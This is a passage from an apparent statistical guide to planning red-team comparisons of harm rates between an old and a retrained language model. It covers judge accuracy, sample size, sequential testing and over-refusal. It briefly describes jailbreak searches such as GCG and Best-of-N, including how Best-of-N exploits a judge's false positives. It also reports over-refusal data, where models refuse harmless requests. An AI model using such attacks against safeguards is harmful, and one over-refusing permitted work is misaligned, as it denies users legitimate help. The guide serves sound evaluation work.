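A study may combine several of these features, with related prompts in each template, repeated responses to each prompt, and two models facing the same attacks. No simple formula covers every such design, but a planner can extend the simulation for independent attempts by adding random effects. These are random amounts that make some templates or prompts more dangerous than others. For the running example, the steps could be:

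1. Draw a random level of danger for each template and for each prompt within it, using earlier test results to decide how widely they should vary.
2. Draw a random benefit from the new training for each template, so that it helps more against some attacks than others.
3. Convert these into a probability of harm for each prompt and model, and check that the averages are still 2% and 1.5%.
4. Simulate every response, then analyse the results with the method planned for the real data, such as one that resamples whole templates.
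5. Repeat the process at least 1,000 times and calculate power, Type S risk and the exaggeration ratio.

The check in step 3 is necessary because a few very dangerous templates can raise the average well above the rate for a typical one. The planner should also run the simulation with no true difference between the models. If much more than 5% of these simulated results are significant, the planned analysis doesn't adequately account for the related attempts. For simpler paired designs, Chandrahas's library can simulate power with a single setting for the correlation between models, though Chandrahas regards its results as only indicative.

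In Pfründer and colleagues' study of attacks on a lie detector, each attacker could rewrite a statement up to ten times, with feedback after every try. The researchers counted the whole sequence as one observation. To choose a sample size, they took the variation between statements and between topics from a pilot of 386 sequences, then simulated 1,000 datasets for each size they considered. Power was 76% with two attacks on each of the pilot's statements (304 sequences in total) and 93% with three.

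Those figures were based on the effect measured in the pilot, which may have been exaggerated, so Pfründer and colleagues repeated the simulations with 75%, 50% and 25% of that effect. At 75%, a study needed roughly 500 to 600 sequences for about 80% power. At 50%, about 1,200 sequences were enough in one version of the simulation, and at 25%, no sample size they tried was large enough.

They settled on a target of 650 and collected 660, allowing for about 10% to be excluded. They ended up excluding 24%, mostly because rewrites were too short or changed the meaning, or because participants failed attention checks, which left 501 sequences. A red team that expects to discard some attempts can include these losses in its simulation, along with the possibility that they will be larger than expected.

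## Checking that both models are measured alike

More attempts reduce sampling error but not bias, which is error that pushes the results in one direction. A judge that mistakes one harmless reply in 50 for a harmful one will do so at the same rate however many replies it reads. The requirement of 10,800 attempts per model assumes that the judge is always right.

### A judge that is equally wrong about both models

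Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true harm rate, the judge reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the old model's true harm rate is 2%, the judge correctly flags 1.80% of all its outputs and wrongly flags another 1.96%, so the observed rate is 3.76%. If the new model's true rate is 1.5%, its observed rate is 3.32%. The observed difference is therefore 0.44 points, smaller than the true difference of 0.50, and more than half of the flagged outputs from each model are harmless.

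The shrinkage factor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, and is 0.88 here. Putting the observed rates into the sample size formula gives 27,700 attempts per model, and a team that ran only 10,800 would have 42% power. The table shows that false positives account for most of the increase.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates, old and new | Observed difference, points | Attempts per model |
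|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00% and 1.50% | 0.50 | 10,800 |
| 90% | 100% | 1.80% and 1.35% | 0.45 | 12,000 |
| 100% | 98% | 3.96% and 3.47% | 0.49 | 23,400 |
| 90% | 98% | 3.76% and 3.32% | 0.44 | 27,700 |

When harm is rare, nearly all outputs are harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. These false alarms add variance to both models' counts and carry no information about harm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in this example switches from overstating to understating at a true harm rate of about 17%.

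### A judge that treats the models differently

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same for both versions. Equal errors still shrink a real difference, as described above, but they can't create a false one. However, safety training often changes how a model writes as well as what it will do, and the change in writing may affect the judge's errors.

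Suppose the training has no effect on harm, and both models have a true harm rate of 2%. But the new model's style is plainer, and the judge's false positive rate falls from 2% on the old model to 1.5% on the new one. The observed harm rates are then 3.76% and 3.27%, an apparent reduction of 0.49 percentage points. A larger sample would not correct this error, and would make the apparent reduction look more certain.

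| Attempts per model | Chance of a significant reduction | Typical 95% interval for the reduction, points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% | −1.8 to 2.8 |
| 10,800 | 50% | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| 27,700 | 88% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Calculations of power, Type S risk and the exaggeration ratio don't account for measurement bias, because they treat sampling as the only source of error. At 27,700 attempts, a planner who expected a cut of half a percentage point would calculate 80% power, almost no risk of a wrong sign and an exaggeration ratio of 1.1. Yet if the training had raised the harm rate from 2% to 2.3%, the same change in style would make the rate appear to fall by 0.22 points, and in a large enough study nearly every significant result would have the wrong sign.

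Differences in style can also hide a real improvement. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for language models that accept audio, reports a human check of 500 of its judge's decisions. The judge had missed three harmful replies and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones. In all 43, the model refused and then added something related but harmless, such as why the request was dangerous. Training a model to explain its refusals might therefore raise the judge's false-positive rate. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would hide the real cut in the running example, with observed rates of 3.76% for the old model and 3.81% for the new one.

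Since nearly all the judge's errors were false positives, *SARSteer* treats its reported harm rates as upper limits and concludes that the defence is probably better than it looks. That conclusion also requires that the judge wrongly flag at least as many replies from the defended model as from the undefended one.

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful systems and still make one look more harmful than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true harm rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. For one system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the observed harm rate is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the observed rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook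 a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. The same arithmetic applies to judges of harmful output, although their task is different.

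### How much the choice of judge matters

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept models' replies fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that attacks a model automatically and reports how often the attacks succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Most of Garak's judges follow simple rules, such as searching for key phrases. Garak's judges disagreed with a language-model judge on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

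To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues had another language model check the replies in those 22 categories. Garak's judges matched this reference model 72% of the time, and the language-model judge matched it 89% of the time. The reference model matched a human's labels on 93% of 200 replies.

They report that harm rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction. They obtained this range by adding and subtracting, from the observed harm rate, the share of replies on which the language-model judge and the reference disagreed. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way, so the range is closer to a worst case than to a 95% interval. For a given attack, the range was similarly wide for all three models, so some of the error might cancel in a comparison. But two models with equally many disagreements could still have errors in opposite directions.

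*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On replies to unaltered requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for Gemma-27B. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because the sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges would look better in ordinary use, since people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, but the flagged replies determine a harm rate.

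A panel of judges may not solve the problem. For several kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong. Scoring the same replies twice doesn't help either. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time on a second reading, but a judge that makes the same mistakes every time would give the same label 100% of the time.

### When two harm rates are comparable

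Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of harm rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two true rates describe comparable things. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its true rate. A judge that treats the models differently violates the second.

A published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model lacked coherence because it measured the attacks differently. It reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request for the first attack and picked the most promising one, but generated only one reply per request for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore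 doesn't show which attack is better.

Harmless requests in a test set can undermine the validity of a measured harm rate. One published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" A developer who tested a training change on such requests could record a lower harm rate only because the new model refuses more harmless requests.

A team has to run the same requests on both models, with the same judge, number of tries, standing instructions, sampling settings and amount of reasoning before answering. Reusing an old published rate is risky because the judge may have changed since. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, says that Google refined its automated tests to reduce false positives and negatives, so the new results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A developer that has stored the old model's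 replies can score them with the new judge.

### Attacks tuned on the old model

Many attacks come from a search. GCG, for instance, adds a string of characters to a request and keeps replacing parts of that string to make the target model more likely to start a compliant reply. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built on the model under test, from transfer attacks, built on a different model. If a team tunes its attacks on the old model and runs them on both, they are direct attacks on the old model but transfer attacks on the new one. Almost any retraining could stop some of those attacks from working, so the new model may look safer even if the retraining had nothing to do with safety.

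Selecting attacks by their results adds to the problem. Suppose a team keeps only the prompts that produced harmful output from the old model on a first try. As in the earlier example of repeated sampling, those prompts might succeed only about 61% of the time in a second run on the same model. Comparing the new model's results with the first run would then wrongly attribute a fall of about 39 percentage points to the training. Running the old model again on the same prompts removes this error, though the attacks would still be tuned to the old model.

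If the attacks were tuned on the old model, the team can develop a second set on the new model, with the same method and effort, and run both sets on both models. Suppose each set succeeds 2% of the time against the model it was tuned on and 1.5% of the time against the other. The training has then probably changed which attacks work without making the model harder to attack. If both sets succeed less often against the new model, the evidence of a real improvement is much stronger.

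Testing the new model with the old attacks is still useful, because jailbreaks already posted online will be transfer attacks on the day the new model comes out. To support a claim about attackers who adapt to the new model, a study needs attacks tuned on that model.

Some attacks also adapt to the judge. Best-of-N tries many variations of a request, up to 10,000 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, a judge would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 87% of the time. In one of that paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

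### Human labels from each model

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the observed rate to the true one. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model this gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 2%. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the two accuracy figures from human-labelled replies. They show that the correction still works when the share of harmful replies differs between the labelled set and the test, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is harmful.

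Error rates estimated from one model's labelled replies don't apply to another model when the two differ in style. In the example with no real change, applying the old model's specificity to the new model gives a corrected rate of 1.44% and increases the false reduction from 0.49 points to 0.56. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a shared correction moved Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind. Using separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. Even when the intervals for the difference include zero, some doubt remains. They did so on maths questions, yet the raw scores still showed a significant gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

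Separate corrections require many labels when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that estimating specificity accurately enough for the running example would take about 15,000 labelled harmless replies from each model, even with unlimited attempts. Having people judge all 10,800 replies from each model would take less work.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach a similar limit for the related problem of showing that one model's failure rate is below a tolerance. They use a small human-labelled sample to estimate the failure rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the tolerance. For a tolerance of 2% and the judge described here, that is 3.76%. They then lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, and compare it with the failure rate the judge reports on a much larger sample. They also derive when this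 method beats using the human labels alone. To show that a model with a true rate of 1.5% is below 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 1%. They warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures.

It takes less work to have people check only the flagged replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checks a sample of them and multiplies each observed rate by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In the running example, a team could check every flagged reply. With 12,000 attempts per model, the judge would flag about 450 replies from the old model and 400 from the new one, and people would confirm about 216 and 162. That would give the comparison 80% power, which would take 27,700 attempts per model with the uncorrected judge. The people checking shouldn't know which model wrote each reply, since they may expect the new one to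 be safer.

This check can't find harmful replies that the judge missed. Labelling a random sample of unflagged replies won't find many either, because a thousand from the old model would include only about two harmful ones. The team can test the judge's sensitivity with replies that people have confirmed as harmful, perhaps from stronger attacks on each model. With 100 replies from each model, the test would have about 80% power to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75%, which would look like a 0.3-point drop in the harm rate.

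### Testing the whole procedure

Comparing a model with itself shows whether the test procedure creates differences. Kaplan ran each of 40 model configurations twice on a set of questions about self-interested behaviour. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for two configurations, which is the number expected by chance. However, results for the same model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, six times the effect in the running example. A team should therefore test both models on the same servers over the same period.

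The team can run this check without extra attempts by splitting the old model's 10,800 attempts into two batches, one run at the beginning of the study and one at the end. With the imperfect judge, comparing the two batches would have 80% power to detect a shift of about 1 point. The comparison cannot show whether the judge treats the new model's style differently, because both batches come from the old model.

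The team should also confirm that the procedure detects a model with a known fault. Kaplan created such models by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the test detected no increase in self-interested behaviour as long as the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, so a team that tested only with reasoning on would have missed the fault.

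Catching a badly flawed model shows only that the test can detect large faults. To check the judge at the scale of the running example, the team could replace 54 of the old model's 10,800 replies with confirmed harmful ones, which would add about half a percentage point to its harm rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity should flag about 49 of them.

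## Planning when the effect size is unknown

The developer in the running example can expect a cut of 0.5 percentage points because it has a record from three earlier rounds of training. A team training against a new kind of attack may have no such record. Any single effect size it puts into the sample size formula is then mostly a guess, and the resulting sample size depends heavily on that guess.

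A team that plans for a cut from 2% to 1% will run about 2,300 attempts per model. If the true cut is only 0.5 points, the study has 25% power, and its significant results will average about twice the true cut. A team that guesses too low and plans for a cut of 0.3 points will run 31,700 attempts per model, nearly three times as many as a 0.5-point cut requires.

Planners who have no evidence about the effect may be tempted to choose an effect size that fits their budget, a practice known as the "sample size samba". *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* (Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues, 2021) reports the same habit among clinical trial planners. For example, a red team with the budget for 2,300 attempts per model could claim to expect a reduction of a full percentage point so that it can report 80% power.

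A null result from that study would be weak evidence that the training did nothing. Suppose the team initially thought the training was equally likely to have done nothing or to have cut the rate by 0.5 points. The study would find no significant difference 95% of the time in the first case and 75% of the time in the second, so a null result should raise the team's belief that the training did nothing only from 50% to 56%. With 10,800 attempts per model, a null result should raise it to 83%.

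### Reporting a range of effects

The simplest remedy is to repeat the design analysis for several effect sizes and publish all the results. The table shows these results for two possible studies, starting from a harm rate of 2%.

| True harm rate of the new model | Attempts per model for 80% power | Power with 2,300 attempts | Exaggeration with 2,300 | Power with 10,800 attempts | Exaggeration with 10,800 |
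|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 31,700 | 12% | 3.2 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 25% | 2.0 | 80% | 1.1 |
| 1.2% | 3,900 | 58% | 1.3 | over 99% | 1.0 |
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 80% | 1.1 | over 99% | 1.0 |

Calculating sample sizes for a range of plausible effects can show that a study is too small even when people disagree about the true effect. Altoè and colleagues did this for a psychology experiment with 67 participants, which had found that reading about an orderly world made people more willing to work towards a goal. They considered standardised effects of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, and regarded the last as extremely optimistic. For 80% power, these effects would require 784, 260 and 128 participants in total. Even the most optimistic effect would require 80 participants for 60% power, so the experiment was too small under all three assumptions. A later replication with 6,506 people found an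 effect of −0.02.

When power is adequate for some effects in the range but not others, as it is with 10,800 attempts, the team still has to decide how much missing a cut of 0.3 points would matter. Leaving out smaller effects can make any study look adequately powered, so the team should explain in the plan why the range ends where it does.

### Assurance

A planner who can say how likely each effect size is can combine the rows into one figure, called assurance, which is power averaged over those probabilities. Suppose the team gives equal odds to three possibilities: the training does nothing, it cuts the harm rate to 1.5%, or it cuts it to 1%. With 2,300 attempts per model, the chance of a correct significant finding is zero in the first case, 25% in the second and 80% in the third, which averages 35%. Including false positives raises the average to 36%, because training that does nothing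 will still appear to be a significant improvement 2.5% of the time. Kunzmann and colleagues prefer to leave false positives out, though they note that most authors now include them.

So a study that the team could have advertised as having 80% power would have less than a 50% chance of finding an improvement. *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses* describes a similar gap in a real trial. The advertised power was 90%, but the probability of success fell to 47.5% when the analysts allowed for uncertainty about the treatment's effect. Even under an optimistic distribution centred close to the planned effect, it was only 76%.

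A larger sample can't raise this probability indefinitely. If A is the chance of a correct significant finding, then in the three-way example:

A = ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (power if the rate falls to 1.5%) + ⅓ × (power if it falls to 1%)

Neither power can exceed 100%, so A can never exceed two thirds. A is 60% with 10,800 attempts per model and just under 67% with 30,000. No sample size would give 80% assurance here. Kunzmann and colleagues show that, in general, the limit is the prior probability that the effect is real. A target just below the limit is also a poor choice. In one of their examples, a relevant effect has a probability of 51%, so a 50% chance of success requires more than 98% power on average when the effect is real.

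A planner can avoid the limit by averaging power only over the cases in which the training works. Kunzmann and colleagues call this average expected power, and it reaches 80% at about 6,800 attempts per model. But it combines nearly 100% power for the full-point cut with only 60% for the half-point cut, so a planner should report the separate figures too.

De Santis, Gubbiotti and Mariani (2025), in *Rethinking Probability of Success as Bayes Utility*, propose also counting correct null results as successes. On this measure, the study has a 67% chance of success with 2,300 attempts per model and 92% with 10,800. This suits a developer who would be as glad to learn that the training is useless as to learn that it works. However, the measure overrates small studies. A study with 500 attempts per model rarely finds an effect, yet its chance of success is 43%. About three quarters of that comes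 from the case in which the training does nothing and the study correctly finds no effect.

All these figures depend on the probabilities the team assigns to the possible effects. If it gives the half-point cut a probability of 60% and the other two possibilities 20% each, the chance of a correct finding with 2,300 attempts falls from 35% to 31%, although the limit rises to 80%. A team with no evidence about the effect has little evidence for choosing these probabilities, so assurance is more useful for showing that a plan is too optimistic than for choosing an exact sample size.

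### A probability interval for the effect

Altoè and colleagues propose a method that requires less detail from the researcher, who sets a lower and an upper limit for the plausible effect and chooses a distribution between them. The distribution can be flat, or a bell curve that peaks midway between the limits and is cut off at them, with a standard deviation of, for example, one sixth of the interval. A program draws 100,000 effects from the distribution, calculates power, Type S risk and the exaggeration ratio for each, and reports the averages. For a study with 31 people per group and a standardised effect between 0.20 and 0.60, average power is 35% and the average exaggeration ratio is 1.73.

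The method was described for judging finished studies, but the arithmetic is the same for a planned one. In the running example, the team might believe that the cut lies between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. With 10,800 attempts per model, power is 80% for a cut of exactly 0.5 points. It averages 77% if the team's uncertainty follows a bell curve and 71% if every value in the interval is equally likely.

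The study would perform worse than these averages if the true cut were at the interval's lower limit of 0.2 points. Power would be only 19%, and significant results would overstate the cut by a factor of 2.3. Because the interval excludes zero, the method also doesn't account for the chance that the training doesn't work.

### Correcting the baseline midway

The team can check some of its assumptions during the study, including the baseline harm rate, which determines most of the variance. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a blinded way to do this, in which researchers recalculate the sample size from the overall success rate without learning which group produced which results.

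A red team could have a script report only the total number of harmful outputs after 2,000 attempts on each model. If the harm rates are 2% and 1.5%, the expected total is 70. Suppose the total is 35, or 0.875% of all attempts. There are two ways to revise the plan, and they lead in opposite directions:

- If the team still expects the training to remove a quarter of harmful outputs, the implied rates are 1% and 0.75%, and the study needs 21,800 attempts per model.
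- If it still expects a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the implied rates are about 1.1% and 0.6%, and the study needs only 5,400.

The plan must specify in advance which assumption stays fixed. In the running example, this should be the proportional cut, because the developer derived the 0.5 points from a typical cut of about 25%. The revised sample size is still rough, because with only 35 harmful outputs, the uncertainty in the overall rate alone allows anything from about 16,000 to 31,000 attempts. A low total of harmful outputs could also mean that the training has worked better than expected, in which case the extra attempts would be unnecessary. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* adds that recalculations more often increase a sample than reduce it, sometimes beyond what the researchers can afford, so the plan needs an upper limit.

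The team should not recalculate from the observed difference between the models, which is unreliable for the same reason as a pilot result. According to the same guidance, recalculating from unblinded results without a suitable preplanned method may double the false positive rate. RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors* reports that an international guideline on adaptive trials calls for stricter safeguards when researchers adjust the sample size unblinded than when they adjust it blinded.

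*Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* shows that even a blinded recalculation can increase false positives if other outcomes reveal the groups. Language models are easy to recognise, for example from the length of their replies, so it is safer for the team to see only the total count. Even a perfectly blind recalculation corrects only the baseline and provides no evidence about the original unknown, which is how well the training works.

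### Testing in stages

A sequential design lets the team stop at the first check where the difference passes a stricter threshold, so the study tends to end sooner when the real effect is larger. A common version, the Pocock design, uses the same threshold at every check. With five equally spaced checks, the difference has to reach 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power in the running example raises the maximum sample from 10,800 to about 13,300 attempts per model.

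The table shows what would happen if the true cut is 0.5 points.

| Check | Attempts per model so far | Smallest significant cut, points | Chance of stopping here with a significant improvement | Average observed cut if so, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,650 | 0.87 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5,300 | 0.61 | 20% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 19% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10,600 | 0.43 | 15% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 13,300 | 0.39 | 11% | 0.45 |

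On average, the study would end after about 8,600 attempts per model, a fifth fewer than in the fixed design. If the true cut is a full point, the average falls to about 3,500. If the training has no effect, the team will usually run all 13,300. The sample size therefore adapts to the true effect, but the team still has to assume an effect size to set the maximum.

As the last column shows, significant results across all five checks average 0.69 points, which is 37% too high, compared with 12% in the fixed design. The selection for significance that Gelman and Carlin warn about is strongest at the first check, where the study can end only if the estimated cut is at least 0.87 points, and much of a cut that large has to come from chance. Studies in which chance makes the training look less effective continue, and the additional data dilute their early errors. The corrected threshold controls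 false positives but does not correct the estimate.

A design that is stricter at the start reduces the problem. The O'Brien–Fleming version requires 4.56 standard errors at the first of five checks and 2.04 at the last. About 8% of studies would stop by the second check, compared with over a third under Pocock's version, and the maximum sample is only about 11,100 attempts per model. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) shows how to build a sequential test that exactly matches any conventional test once all the planned data are in.

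The team could also stop once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often an evaluator checks them. When harm is rare, the width of the interval for the difference between models depends mainly on the total number of harmful outputs and hardly at all on which model produced them. Stopping at a chosen width therefore causes almost no exaggeration of that difference.

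### Tests that allow a check at any time

Group-sequential designs normally require the team to fix the number of checks in advance. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read financial charts, points out that evaluators routinely stop early for unplanned reasons, such as an exhausted budget or a provider withdrawing a model. Always-valid tests, also called anytime-valid tests, remain valid when this happens.

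Many sequential tests work like a series of bets. Suppose a team alternates attempts between the old and new models. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction of it, at even odds, that the next harmful output will come from the old model. If the models are equally safe, each harmful output is equally likely to come from either, so the bets make no profit on average and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake of 20 is therefore enough to reject equal safety at the 5% level. A two-sided test adds a second series of bets in the other direction and requires one of the stakes to reach 40.

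If the rates are 2% and 1.5%, about 57% of harmful outputs come from the old model, and the best bet is about 14% of the stake. With that bet, the stake reaches 40 after roughly 360 harmful outputs on average, or 10,300 attempts per model. But a team that expected the training to halve the harm rate would bet a third of its stake each time. With a true split of 57 to 43, the losses would outweigh the gains, and the stake would tend to shrink however long the study ran. Assuming the wrong effect size can therefore ruin a sequential test as well as a fixed one. To guard against this, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* adjusts the size of each bet based on the results so far.

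### Sequential tests of language models

Interest in these methods has grown quickly, though mostly for tests of ability. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a Pocock design to 1,000 pairs of models from a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Pairs differing by more than 2 points usually needed at most 40% of the examples. Pairs within 1.2 points typically needed all of them, and about 24% of pairs remained unseparated. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) reports more generally that the savings depend on difficulty.

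Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample. The comparison favors sequential testing because the fixed sample had 1,200 examples, while the sequential one could continue to about 14,400. They acknowledge that their fixed-sample analysis is more powerful at any given sample size. The sequential method's advantage came from being able to continue when the answer was unclear.

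The closest example to a red-team comparison measures toxic language. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. They then used a betting test to compare the toxicity of each version's replies with the original's. For one model, Llama 3, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared a model with itself, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. But removing safety training is a much larger change than a cut from 2% to 1.5%. The test also covers any change in the distribution of scores, so a developer would still need to estimate whether harm had risen or fallen, and by how much.

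Other recent work tries to reduce the number of human labels needed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) asks people to label only cases where the old and new models give different answers, since the others can't change the comparison. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling at random. The paper excludes open-ended replies scored by a judge, which make up most red-team data. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports a related obstacle to certifying that an update had not affected other behaviour. In open-ended chat, processing the prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies.

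Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a judge's predictions to choose which replies people should label, and stop once they can call an update better, worse or negligibly different. They warn against checking the replies on which the judge is confident only rarely, because one confident mistake could then outweigh many other labels. The test would have to use cautious bets, so it would take longer to finish.

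Even when a study can stop at any time, a team comparing two harm rates has to keep its attack set fixed, because a sample that deliberately seeks out difficult cases can't estimate an average rate. Such a sample can still show whether a serious weakness exists. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor pursue the kinds of input where the system looked weakest, and sometimes reached a firm conclusion on that question after as few as 20 observations.

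### Working within a fixed budget

A team that has no credible effect size and cannot extend the study can still calculate the smallest effect its budget could detect. From a baseline of 2%, a study with 1,000 attempts per model has 80% power to detect a cut of about 1.4 percentage points. With 5,000 attempts it can detect a cut of about 0.7 points, and with 20,000 about 0.37. This is the same calculation as working backwards from the budget, but the team reports the result as a limit of the study, not as the effect it expects.

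The team should also report how the study would perform for smaller effects. With 5,000 attempts per model, for example, the team could report that the study has 80% power to detect a cut of 0.7 points but only 48% power to detect a cut of 0.5. It could add that a significant result would overstate a 0.5-point cut by about 40% on average, and that the 95% interval will extend about half a point either side of the estimate. Readers would then know in advance that a null result could not rule out a useful improvement.

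Aiming below 80% power can be reasonable if the team is open about it. In an example from Altoè and colleagues, a study needs 252 people per group for 80% power but only 158 for 60%, and the lower target raises the exaggeration ratio from 1.13 to 1.30. Altoè and colleagues leave the choice to researchers, partly because a rigid 80% requirement can encourage people to exaggerate the effects they expect.

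When a study's size is capped far below what it needs, they recommend presenting the results as purely descriptive, looking for ways to improve the measurements, and considering whether to run the study at all. A red team could test both models on the same prompts or find attacks that succeed more often, since either can increase power without more attempts. Whether it should ask for a larger budget instead depends on what decision the result would change.

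## Planning for over-refusal and for several harm categories

A new model that behaved like the old one but also refused one request in four at random would meet the target in the running example, because its harm rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%. A study with 10,800 attempts per model would probably find the drop significant. But if the old model declined 3% of harmless requests, the new one would decline about 27%. Counting harmful outputs can't distinguish this model from one with better safety training, so the plan also has to measure over-refusal.

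Real training is less crude, but it can have a similar side effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that a model trained to reject more harmful requests may also reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process. In Anthropic's cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

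### How testers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, 25 of each of ten types, including questions about violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, which catch models that comply with everything.

Röttger and colleagues separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 14% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 15.6%, so counting partial refusals raises its over-refusal rate from 14% to 29.6%. The plan should specify whether partial refusals count. The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters.

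Those results are from 2023, and leading models now refuse far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reports overall rates from 0% to 1.54% for five recent Claude models. Rates vary more among the smaller research models in two papers on new safety methods, *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) and *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026). Each row of the table gives the rate for the comparison model first, then the rate for the newer or modified one.

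| Test | Harmless prompts | Rates compared |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, in *Toward Stable Value Alignment* | 250 | 14.8% and 16.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, in *Dialectics of Alignment* | 913 | 1.33% and 1.86% |
| Election questions, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the consumer site | 300 | 0.33% and 0% |
| Permitted security tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | 61, each run ten times | 0.3% and 1.6% (tasks not completed) |

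Most of these differences amount to a few replies. Mythos 5.1 would score 1.6% on the security tasks if it failed one task in all ten runs and completed every other task.

### Why a non-significant rise proves little

The XSTest rates correspond to 37 refusals before the change and 41 after it. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* calls the increase modest and takes it as a sign that the method mainly affects unsafe requests. If the two sets of replies were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a fall of 4.8 percentage points to a rise of 8.0. A paired analysis would narrow the interval, but the data would still be compatible with both no change and a rise of several points.

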